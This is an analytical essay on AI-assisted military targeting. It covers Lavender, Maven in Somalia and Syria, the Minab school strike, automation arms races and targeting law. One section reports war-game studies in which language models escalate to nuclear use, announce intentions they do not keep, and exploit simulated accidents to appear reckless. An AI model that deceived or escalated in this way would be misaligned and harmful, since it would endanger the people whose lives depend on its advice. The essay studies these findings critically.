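*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) describes how the Israeli army chose people to bomb in the first weeks of the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. It relies on the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said that the Lavender system used surveillance data to score almost everyone in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Officers chose the score above which a person became a potential target. According to +972 Magazine, which published the investigation with the Hebrew site Local Call, the system marked as many as 37,000 people.

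The army had checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90% of them correct. It then let officers adopt the list without examining the intelligence behind each name. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure that the person was a man. The armed groups have no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. This check could not catch a mistake if the person wrongly listed was a man, such as a brother who had been given a militant's phone.

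At 20 seconds each, 37,000 reviews would take about 206 hours. If 10% of the names were wrong, the list included 3,700 people who did not belong on it. These figures are only illustrative, because the 20-second estimate comes from one officer and nobody has shown that the army reviewed or attacked everyone Lavender marked. But they suggest that a shortage of staff does not explain the short checks. Fifty officers could have reviewed the whole list in about four hours, or in about 15 eight-hour days at ten minutes per name, which a large army could have managed.

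Much of the harm also followed from human decisions. According to Abraham, the army preferred to bomb low-ranking suspects at home and allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each one. The Conversation reports that another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted the military when a marked person returned home. Under those rules, strikes based on an error-free list would still have killed many relatives and neighbours. Gaza's health ministry counted about 15,000 dead in the first six weeks, a figure that does not separate fighters from civilians. Nobody has published how many of them died in strikes that began with a Lavender score.

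The Israeli military told the Guardian in April 2024 that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts who is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, denied that the database is a list of people it may attack, and said that analysts must examine every target independently. Its claim that it does not use prediction contradicts the officers' account, but the rest of its reply could be consistent with that account. Officers can treat a database as a target list whatever its purpose, and a rule that requires a check does not establish how long each check took, as logs of the reviews would.

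Israel acknowledges a second system, Habsora, which nominates buildings. The Conversation quotes a former intelligence officer who called it "a mass assassination factory". Before the war, Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that Israel used to find 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the system had produced 100 in a day. If his numbers are right, Habsora probably added to the destruction, even if it identified every building correctly.

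### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven's detection algorithms reached Baledogle, an air base in Somalia used by US special forces, in December 2017. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, compared the two years before that date with the two years after it. The Intercept published the article with Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties and has tracked alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) sets out the counts, from which the deaths per strike follow:

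| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, but strikes also more than doubled. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the increase in deaths per strike accounts for about 19.

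Chance could explain the higher share of harmful strikes. The two shares are about nine of 64 strikes (one in seven) and about 31 of 153 (one in five). If the underlying risk had stayed the same and each strike were independent, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in four.

In March 2017, President Trump changed the rules for strikes in part of Somalia by designating it an area of active hostilities. Until then, a strike there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Donald Bolduc, a retired general who had led US special operations in Africa, said the burden of proof for choosing targets had changed, according to The Intercept (2020).

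These changes could explain both the extra strikes and the higher death rate. They began about eight months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period includes strikes made under both strict and loose rules. Comparing those eight months with the following year would better separate the effect of the rules from that of Maven, although it would leave even fewer strikes to count.

Airwars also relies largely on local accounts, so if journalists and residents reported strikes more thoroughly after 2017, recorded harm would rise even if actual harm did not. Official figures are little help in checking these counts. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that American forces have killed 91 to 167 civilians there since 2007, while the US military acknowledges five. A military that uses looser standards for who is a target may also count fewer of the dead as civilians.

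According to Katrina Manson's history of Maven, the project's first models correctly detected less than 30% of objects in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10%. But analysts in Somalia soon stopped using them, so the models probably led to few strikes, which weakens the case against Maven. Later versions may have led to more. Colin Carroll, who was in charge of integrating Maven, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars, so the military may have tolerated more risk in trying things out there.

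Shabibi does not claim to have proved that Maven raised the toll. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and the article calls it "nigh impossible" to establish the role of AI across enough cases. The article also says, correctly, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, but these figures could easily hide a modest benefit. For example, if looser rules had raised deaths per strike by half and Maven had cut them by a tenth, the rate would have gone from 0.39 to about 0.53, close to what Airwars recorded.

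### The vehicle at Barisha

The clearest known case of AI helping to start an attack on people who say they were civilians comes from Syria. On the night of 26 October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was pointed at the compound. A man named Barakat was 300 metres away, on his way home from an olive press with two friends.

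Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, carrying Barakat and his friends Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. The ground commander called in an attack, and helicopter fire killed both friends. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim of harm. Shabibi writes that the Pentagon opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, but never released the results.

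Maven correctly detected a vehicle on the road, which would count as a success in a test of the detector. If the men were farm workers, as Barakat says, the mistake was in judging what they were doing there. Without that detection, though, the vehicle might well have driven past unnoticed, so the software probably contributed to the deaths. A force that buys a better detector will find more civilians as well as more fighters, and it needs some way to tell them apart in the time available.

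### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel began their war on Iran on 28 February 2026 and, with Maven's help, struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the White House later counted more than 13,000 targets in 38 days and called them all legitimate. News organisations documented the destruction of civilian buildings.

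One of these was the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Earlier counts were higher, at 165 or more in Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) and 175 or more in a Lawfare article by the law professor Rebecca Crootof. The school shares a block with buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, which are a lawful target, as Just Security explains.

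The missile was almost certainly American. According to ProPublica, the investigative group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that the US Navy fires, striking next to the school. A preliminary US assessment also pointed to the United States, and Israel denies any role. President Trump told reporters on 7 March that Iran had done it, but gave no evidence. His administration had still not admitted the strike in mid-October, although Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to a Bloomberg investigation described in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026).

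Explanations of why the strike happened are less certain because they come from unnamed officials. The Washington Post (2026) reported that officials had the wrong intelligence and mistook the building for an arms depot. One of its sources recalled "some confusion on why it was on the target list". The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that the military missed an analyst's note identifying the site as a school, and that the Defense Intelligence Agency was late replacing an old target database. When Bloomberg asked about the database's flaws, the agency did not address them directly and instead pointed to the thorough work of its analysts.

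These accounts are consistent with each other, and the error they describe resembles the one behind the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, when several databases repeated the same outdated entry. O'Connor also lists over-reliance on AI among the reported causes. The public evidence for that is weaker, because no account has shown which part of the software people relied on or what they would otherwise have checked. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former officers and sources familiar with the campaign blame people rather than AI.

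Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, answered for the company in an October interview (CBS News, *Transcript*, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, at the time of the strike. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, does not know what role Claude played, if any (Stan, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*, 2026), so outsiders have little hope of finding out.

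The speed of the opening attack also does not clearly explain the strike on the school. A school is a fixed target, and if planners listed the building before the war, they had far more than 86 seconds to check it. Without Maven, the United States might have struck fewer targets that day, but a shorter list could easily have included naval buildings near the Strait of Hormuz too. However, analysts can give each target on a long list less attention, even when they have weeks.

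Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that asking whether AI mistook a school for a military target is too narrow, because AI can amplify failures that already exist. This seems plausible for Minab. Software may make an outdated entry look current by copying it onto a polished map, and turning entries into strikes faster leaves people less opportunity to raise doubts. It is up to the Pentagon's inquiry to establish whether either happened there.

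In March, the US military opened a formal investigation into the Iran school strike and interviewed service members involved. The Jerusalem Post, citing CNN, reported a delay to a related intelligence review (*Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). In July, members of Congress demanded the investigation's findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials intended to hold back the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The Pentagon had still not published it by 26 November.

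### The claim that AI reduces civilian harm

People made deadly targeting mistakes before they had AI targeting software. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites the 2015 American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people two years before Maven existed. A fair test of AI would compare it with the people and databases it replaces.

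Supporters expect better identification to prevent some of these deaths. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but the published reply includes no error rates. In the 2024 figures that put Maven well behind human analysts, its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*). Newer detectors may do much better, but even one that never confused a truck with a launcher could not have shown the Americans at Barisha who was in the vehicle.

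Data on where civilians are would address that gap more directly. Before a strike, software could compare the target with lists of schools and hospitals, recent satellite images and signs of daily life. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that automatically comparing targets with services such as Google Maps could flag odd entries for a person to review.

Such a check could take little analyst time. If a program compared 13,000 targets with public maps and flagged 2% of them, analysts would have 260 cases to review, which would take about 43 hours at ten minutes each. Public maps would also be a reasonably independent source, unlike a second military database copied from the first. The check would miss schools that are not on the map. An enemy could also label a missile store as a school, so a flag should lead to a closer look instead of an automatic cancellation. In Minab,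 an analyst had apparently already written the warning, and the software would have needed to show it to whoever approved the strike.

Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features, so they do not get them. In his experience, civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and AI that copies existing tasks can speed up these errors. Lewis thinks the greatest risk is that nobody assesses the results afterwards.

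A lower error rate would also have to outweigh any increase in the number of strikes. In Somalia, about nine of the 64 earlier strikes reportedly harmed civilians. After strikes rose to 153, the share that harmed civilians would have had to fall from one in seven to one in 17 to keep the number at nine.

The evidence so far that AI-assisted targeting reduces civilian harm consists of plausible mechanisms and company statements. No public study compares civilian harm from similar strikes with and without AI. The claim is therefore unproven, though it could be true, and a well-designed check on target lists could save many lives.

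### Records that would settle attribution

Militaries probably hold much of what an investigator would need, including the tags that Maven attaches to its data. For any single strike, these are the records that matter most:

| Record | What it would establish |
|---|---|
| The first nomination, with its source, score and software version | Whether a person or a program proposed the target |
| The history of the database entry, including notes and dates | Whether the information was wrong before the software used it |
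| A copy of what the reviewer saw, with the time spent on each screen | Whether the reviewer could have found the error and tried to |
| Nominations rejected by the same reviewers | Whether they regularly refused bad targets |
| The rules and permitted civilian harm at the time | Whether officers expected the deaths and accepted them |
| The assessment after the strike, including reports from residents | Who died and whether the intended target was there |

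For Lavender, records of how long reviewers spent on each target would directly test the 20-second claim. For Barisha, video from before the attack would help show what the commander knew about the vehicle. For Minab, the history of the database entry matters most, because it could show who knew the building was a school and whether Maven displayed the analyst's note.

Measuring the effect of AI across a whole war would take many such files. If software reduced the share of strikes that harm civilians from one in seven to one in ten, researchers would need roughly 900 strikes with the software and 900 comparable ones without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Somalia had 217 strikes in four years. The Iran war had more than enough strikes, provided that some targets came from people working without AI and that the military recorded which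 ones.

Congress already requires a yearly report on civilian harm, and the Pentagon could add to it whether AI nominated or ranked each target. In the latest report, the military accepted that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). But *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has cut key civilian-protection staff, scrapped a records database, and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work.

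## Why opponents push each other to automate, and how that can escalate

Armed forces may speed up their targeting even when they know their checks are weak, because they fear that an opponent will speed up first. Suppose the crew of the coastal missile battery moves its launchers every 30 minutes. A headquarters that needs 45 minutes to get from a satellite image to an impact will hit an empty field every time. One that needs 20 minutes can hit the launchers if the satellite photographs them within ten minutes of their arrival. If the crew then starts using software to predict satellite passes and moves every 15 minutes, the headquarters is too slow again and has a reason to automate more of its work.

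### From Boyd's loop to "speed wins"

John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot, gave this argument its best-known form in briefings from the 1970s onwards. He described fighting as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, known as the OODA loop. On a slide reproduced in *Boyd's Big Ideas* (Slightly East of New, 2010), he recommends operating "at a faster tempo or rhythm than our adversaries" or, better yet, getting inside their cycle. The slower side then keeps responding to a situation that has already changed, and can no longer make sense of the battle.

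INFORMS (2010), a society for operations research, calls the common rule that the shorter OODA loop always wins an oversimplification. A study of Boyd quoted in TaoSecurity's *Not So Fast! Boyd OODA Looping Is More Than Speed* (2015) puts more weight on relative tempo and on varying it so that the enemy cannot recognise a pattern. On this reading, a force that reacts instantly to every feint may still be easy to manipulate.

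In its AI strategy of 9 January, the Department of War (2026) called military AI a race in which "speed wins". It told its staff to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", which roughly means AI that does not reliably do what its users intend. The department also launched Agent Network, which covers work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". It said that troops should get new commercial models within 30 days of public release, and that it would review the budgets of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI.

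Speed in this document mostly refers to how quickly the department learns and adopts new technology. A military could update its software every month and still give each officer ten minutes per target. But the department also lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to remove, and a board that meets monthly can waive requirements not set by law. Faster adoption may therefore leave less time to find out how a new model fails.

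### What China is asking for

Chinese leaders describe their military's modernisation as a move from machinery to networks and data, and then to "intelligentization", the use of AI and other new technologies. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, CSET, 2026) connects this to two concepts. In system destruction warfare, the Chinese military would paralyse an opponent by striking its communications, sensors and command systems. In multi-domain precision warfare, it would use AI to help find and hit the weak points in those systems. The paper describes the Chinese aim in Boyd's terms, as a faster and better OODA loop.

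Their evidence comes from more than 9,000 AI-related requests to suppliers that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. The requests include:

- decision-support tools that predict political events or coordinate forces in several domains, including one system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles
- software that recognises submarines by their sound and combines sensor data to track ships
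- algorithms that work out a satellite's orbit and detect anomalies in it, and tools to interfere with satellite communications
- a cyber-defence platform that traces intruders to their origin and helps operators choose a response

Some of these requests are ambiguous because the space documents are short, "algorithm" may mean ordinary orbital mechanics, and the Chinese word for "target" can simply mean an object to detect. Most of the requests have small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they are for experiments. They don't show whether anything worked or entered service. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* looks beyond requests to contract awards, counting 2,857 awards to 1,560 organisations over the same two years, but an award isn't evidence of a working system either.

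Each side worries about falling behind. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* draws on 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022, whose writers see AI as a chance to catch up with or overtake the United States. Many of them fear that China remains behind. China also has a reason to automate that is unrelated to American software. According to Probasco and colleagues, its military wants decision-support systems partly because it does not trust its own officers' judgement.

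### A two-player game

A simple game shows how two countries can both automate and both end up worse off. Suppose the faster side gains 4 points and the slower side loses 4. Each country that automates also adds a risk of accidental war that takes 3 points from each country. The numbers are only illustrative.

| | B stays slow | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays slow** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −7, B: 1 |
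| **A automates** | A: 1, B: −7 | A: −6, B: −6 |

If B stays slow, A gets 1 point by automating and 0 by staying slow. If B automates, A gets −6 by automating and −7 by staying slow. Whatever B does, A is one point better off automating, and B faces the same choice. Both automate and get −6, although both would have got 0 if both had stayed slow. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

This result holds only if the advantage from speed (4) is larger than the risk that a country adds by automating (3). Each country ignores the 7 points of harm it does to the other when it automates. If the software delivered its speed advantage only half the time, the average advantage would fall to 2 points. Automating would then leave a country one point worse off whatever the other did, so both would stay slow. But a government that overestimated its software's reliability would still automate.

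If two automated forces can set each other off, their combined risk may be greater than the sum of their separate risks, perhaps 10 points instead of 6. A country facing an automated opponent would then do better to stay slow (−7) than to automate (−10), but it would still prefer to be the only one to automate. This is the game of chicken, in which each side wants to commit first and make the other give way. Survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) suggest that such commitments can work. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports their finding that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because these systems reduce human control.

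Verification would change the original game by letting each country stay slow for as long as it saw the other doing so. Suppose the payoffs repeat every year and a country that discovers cheating automates too. A country that cheated undetected for six years would gain 6 points and lose them all in the seventh, when both had automated. Even inspections that took years to detect cheating would therefore discourage it in peacetime, though they would help less if a war started before the cheating was discovered.

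It is very hard for a country to verify that its opponent has limited what its military software can do. Inspectors can count missiles, but as the Patriot case showed, the same launcher can wait for an operator or fire by itself, depending on its mode. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), no method exists to verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. The opponent could also update its model soon after an inspection.

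### How automated responses become warnings

Two forces can escalate without either wanting a larger war if each one's defensive response looks like preparation for an attack. In a hypothetical crisis over the strait, this might happen as follows:

1. The crew of the coastal battery switches on its radar for a routine test. Country A's software classifies this as preparation to fire and jams the radar.
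2. Country B's software treats jamming as the first sign of an air attack. It orders the launchers to disperse and switches on three more radars.
3. A's software detects the moving launchers and the new radars, which match its pattern for an imminent attack. It starts a prepared cyberattack on the network that connects them.
4. That network also carries data from B's nuclear early-warning radars. Part of B's warning display goes blank, and its leaders have to decide whether a nuclear attack has begun.

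A person at any of these steps could have waited or called the other side. People also misread each other, as the crew of USS Vincennes did in a few minutes. Automation leaves people less time to notice a mistake and may repeat it at every site that runs the software.

Events in space and cyberspace are especially easy to misread. An operator can lose contact with a satellite because of a fault, debris, jamming or an attack, and may not know which for hours. An intruder in a military network may intend to spy or to disable it, and the first signs can be the same. The concept of system destruction warfare makes the worst interpretation more plausible, because such an attack would begin by disabling satellites and networks. An enemy or a third party could also feed false signals to a warning system.

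Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, warns that the danger grows when nuclear and conventional forces share command systems, because a purely conventional attack may then threaten the nuclear forces too. Leaders who fear losing a fast war before they have time to think might also adopt riskier rules for nuclear weapons, such as launching on warning, before any missile has landed, or giving local commanders advance permission to fire.

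In 1983, the Soviet early-warning system Oko reported incoming American missiles. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Although Oko did not use machine learning, the case shows that a country loses a human check on false alarms if it removes the watch officer or trains future officers to trust the display.

### Flash crashes and "flash war"

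In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, compared such a spiral to the stock-market crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell by several percent within minutes and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. US regulators found that a fund's program had begun selling a very large number of futures contracts without regard to price or time. Other programs bought the contracts, resold them to each other and then largely withdrew from the market. Scharre worries that military systems could interact similarly and start a "flash war" before anyone understood what was happening.

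The comparison is apt in one respect, because each program can follow its instructions while their interaction produces a result nobody intended. Testing one country's system by itself would not reveal this, and opponents don't share their software for joint tests.

In other respects, war is more dangerous than trading. An automatic five-second pause at a Chicago exchange helped stop the fall, and exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. Scharre recognises that war has no referee to call a time-out, and nobody can cancel a missile strike afterwards.

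But most military action is also much slower. A program can sell a share in a fraction of a millisecond, while a ship needs hours to reach the strait and a launcher needs minutes to reload. Unlike trading firms, many units also need a person's approval to act. A flash war therefore seems most plausible where both sides already rely on machines to react within seconds, as in cyberspace, electronic warfare, missile defence and drone battles. General James Rainey, then head of Army Futures Command, wrote in a foreword to Wright, Miklaucic and Veazie (2025), *Human, Machine, War*, that he expected AI-enabled robots to fight each other "at machine speed" before long. Such a clash would start a larger war only if it led people, or systems they had given wider authority, to use other weapons.

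### What language models do in war games

Language models may also influence the slower decisions, since planners already use them to draft options. In Payne's experiment, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides secretly chose from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced what they intended to do, but could lie. Occasionally the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

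| Model | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The middle column partly explains the alarming results in the first. Threatening to attack the enemy's homeland ranks above using a tactical weapon on the battlefield, so a model could pass the lower threshold without firing anything. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars came from simulated accidents, although it had already chosen a nuclear campaign in one and a final nuclear warning in the other. Gemini chose all-out war once.

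No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games, and the other side could not tell them from deliberate moves. Some players tried to benefit from their own accidents by letting the opponent think they were reckless.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. It lost every open-ended game against the other models and rarely went nuclear, but with a fixed final turn it won 75% and reached the tactical nuclear level every time. The deadlines gave the models fewer turns but no less time to think about each one, so these results don't show how the models act when they have to decide faster. A player on the last turn has little to fear from retaliation and may have a lot to gain from a gamble. Payne also built the deadlines into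 particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the story.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) report results that seem much calmer. They asked eight models for advice on 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, repeated every prompt five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. The share of answers that recommended either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

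These two sets of results conflict less than they appear to, because a small chance of escalation in each answer can add up to a large one over a long crisis. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If a model had an 8% chance of choosing a nuclear threat or strike on each turn, independently of the others, it would do so at least once in about 74% of games. The remaining difference may come from the task, since Payne's models were playing to win and Jensen and colleagues' models were giving advice.

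The advice was also unstable. All five repeats agreed on only 43% of the crisis prompts, and on 24% of prompts the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. An officer who asks once would not know how much the answer depends on chance. The models recommended nuclear options at an average rate of 31% when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though some of that gap may reflect real differences in strategy.

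Neither experiment compared the models with people. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six models with groups of American graduate students in four crisis simulations. The models matched the students' choices 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. Both the models and the students chose more severe actions as the crises went on, so escalation is not unique to machines. The models mostly explained their choices in terms of cooperation and stability, which suggests that a reassuring explanation is a poor guide to how severe a plan is.

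Users can reduce escalation with simple instructions and settings. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) had a small model, Mistral-7B, play eight countries for 14 simulated days. In an earlier version of this war game, by Rivera and colleagues, all five models tested had escalated. A prompt to think about de-escalation before acting cut the average escalation score by 57%, and a setting that made the model's output less random cut it by 48%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models are premature. But they tested only one model, with ten runs per condition, and did not measure whether the countries that escalated less achieved their goals. A government that feared losing could also omit the instruction or tell the model to escalate.

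### Secure forces and better decisions

Horowitz doubts that countries will automate their nuclear forces as readily as the two-player game implies. Militaries want their weapons to work, and leaders dislike giving up control over their use. Above all, a country that is confident it could retaliate after a nuclear attack gains little from a system that reacts in seconds. In the game, this confidence would reduce the 4-point advantage from speed, perhaps to less than the 3-point risk.

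The argument implies that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would be more tempted to automate than the United States, because their nuclear forces are more vulnerable. Horowitz adds that autocrats may prefer machines to soldiers who might disobey.

AI could also weaken the confidence this restraint depends on, if it helps an opponent find missile submarines and mobile launchers. China has shown interest in part of that task by requesting submarine-detection software, though it probably has American attack submarines in mind as well. Horowitz considers success far from certain. Underwater drones have limited power and communicate poorly, and mobile launchers can move after a sensor finds them and before a missile arrives. But leaders respond to what they believe about their forces, so exaggerated claims about AI surveillance could also be destabilising.

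Horowitz expects the danger to be greatest early in a technology's life, when people trust it more than they should. He acknowledges that there is almost no evidence yet about AI in nuclear forces, so his argument is a prediction. His argument is also less reassuring about conventional forces, because the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons does not protect a ship from a fast missile.

Whether faster decisions help depends on how much harm mistakes do. Suppose one headquarters makes six decisions an hour and gets 60% right, while another makes three and gets 90% right. The faster one makes 3.6 good decisions an hour and the slower one 2.7, so the faster one is ahead if mistakes do no harm. If each mistake does as much harm as a good decision does good, the slower one is ahead by a net 2.4 to 1.2. The speeds in the Air Force's DASH trials are therefore weak evidence of military advantage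 without the error rates and the harm each error does.

Lawrence Freedman, a historian of strategy, draws a similar distinction in another foreword to *Human, Machine, War*. Machines are excellent at working out where an incoming missile will land and which interceptor can reach it, because the problem is narrow and data is plentiful. Many other military problems involve priorities, scarce resources and unreliable information, and an answer in eight seconds may be no better than one in an hour.

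Fast software can give people more time to decide. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and software confirms the launch after two minutes instead of eight, leaders gain six minutes to consult another sensor or call the other side. Horowitz sees this as a benefit of AI in early warning. But leaders who expect a first strike may fire sooner instead.

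## What rules and doctrine require of the humans in charge

Even when an opponent has faster software, the laws of war require the people who plan or decide on an attack to know certain things before launching it. The main rules on attacks are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified the treaty but accepts its basic principles as customary law.

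### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Distinction requires attackers to target only fighters and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage at that time. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The duty to take precautions requires planners to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if they learn it would break either of the other rules.

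| Rule | What the commander must know about the missile battery |
|---|---|
| Distinction | Whether the four trucks are launchers and are still at the site |
| Proportionality | How many people in the fishing village the strike would probably kill or injure, and what it would achieve for the convoy |
| Precautions | What else the staff can check before the convoy arrives, whether a smaller warhead or a later hour would spare people, and whether anyone can still divert the missiles |

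Software can help with much of this: a detector can classify the trucks, and a blast model can estimate deaths in the village. But deciding whether those deaths would be "excessive" means weighing them against a military advantage, and the law provides no formula for that. A commander who accepts the top-ranked plan without knowing how heavily the software penalises civilian harm has let a programmer make part of the judgement on proportionality.

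The law judges commanders on what they could reasonably have known at the time. After the Second World War, an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway, because he had honestly but wrongly believed that Soviet troops were about to pursue him. By the same reasoning, an officer who kills civilians after trusting a wrong label in good faith may not have broken the law.

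The duty to verify limits this excuse. If a drone could have looked at the trucks within two minutes, and the convoy was still hours away, an officer who never asked for the drone may have broken the rule on precautions. Just Security points out that excessive trust in software makes it harder for people to ensure that its use is lawful. Better sensors can also make the duty more demanding, because they make more checks feasible.

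### Who validates and approves a target

US joint doctrine divides the work before an attack between staff and the commander. Intelligence staff vet a target by assessing whether the information behind it is accurate. Staff then validate it by checking that it serves the commander's objectives and complies with the laws of war and the rules of engagement. The joint force commander or a delegate approves it. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) describes a Pentagon manual on these procedures. The manual warns in bold type that a failure of diligence can have "negative strategic repercussions".

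Army headquarters use a cycle of four steps: decide, detect, deliver and assess. In the first step, the commander approves the kinds of target that matter most, and the staff sets standards for how precise and recent a report must be before anyone may treat the reported object as a target. For mobile launchers, a headquarters might require a position accurate to within 50 metres and no more than ten minutes old. The forty-minute-old image of the coastal battery would fail that test, whatever confidence score the detector gave it.

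Amoussou (2026) reports in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* that the Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine in April 2026 that gives AI a larger role in designating targets. The text is not public, and the report relies on internal documents that Bloomberg obtained. Wondrasek (2026) also relies on Bloomberg in *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, quoting a reference to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and concluding that commanders will now supervise strikes that software starts.

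That inference rests heavily on one phrase, which may describe where the technology is heading rather than authorise anyone to use it that way. The doctrine reportedly also warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". Until the Pentagon publishes the text, outsiders can't tell whether a person must still approve each target.

### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense has a separate policy for weapons that can act on their own, Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. Designers of both kinds must allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force.

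The directive requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Those who authorise or operate the weapons must use appropriate care and follow the laws of war, according to a Department of Defense summary. The directive bans no particular weapon, as a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense (2023).

"Appropriate" has no clear definition, as Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* notes. American diplomats have defended the lack of a definition in international talks, arguing that no single level of judgement suits every weapon and situation. They have a point, since a gun that shoots down incoming shells needs different supervision from a drone that hunts for trucks. But the word doesn't help an officer decide whether ten seconds per target is enough.

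A weapon's category can also depend on how a force chooses to operate it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, observes that the military fields some weapons as semi-autonomous only because of policy, although they could act autonomously. For such a weapon, an order could remove the human from the decision without any change to the hardware.

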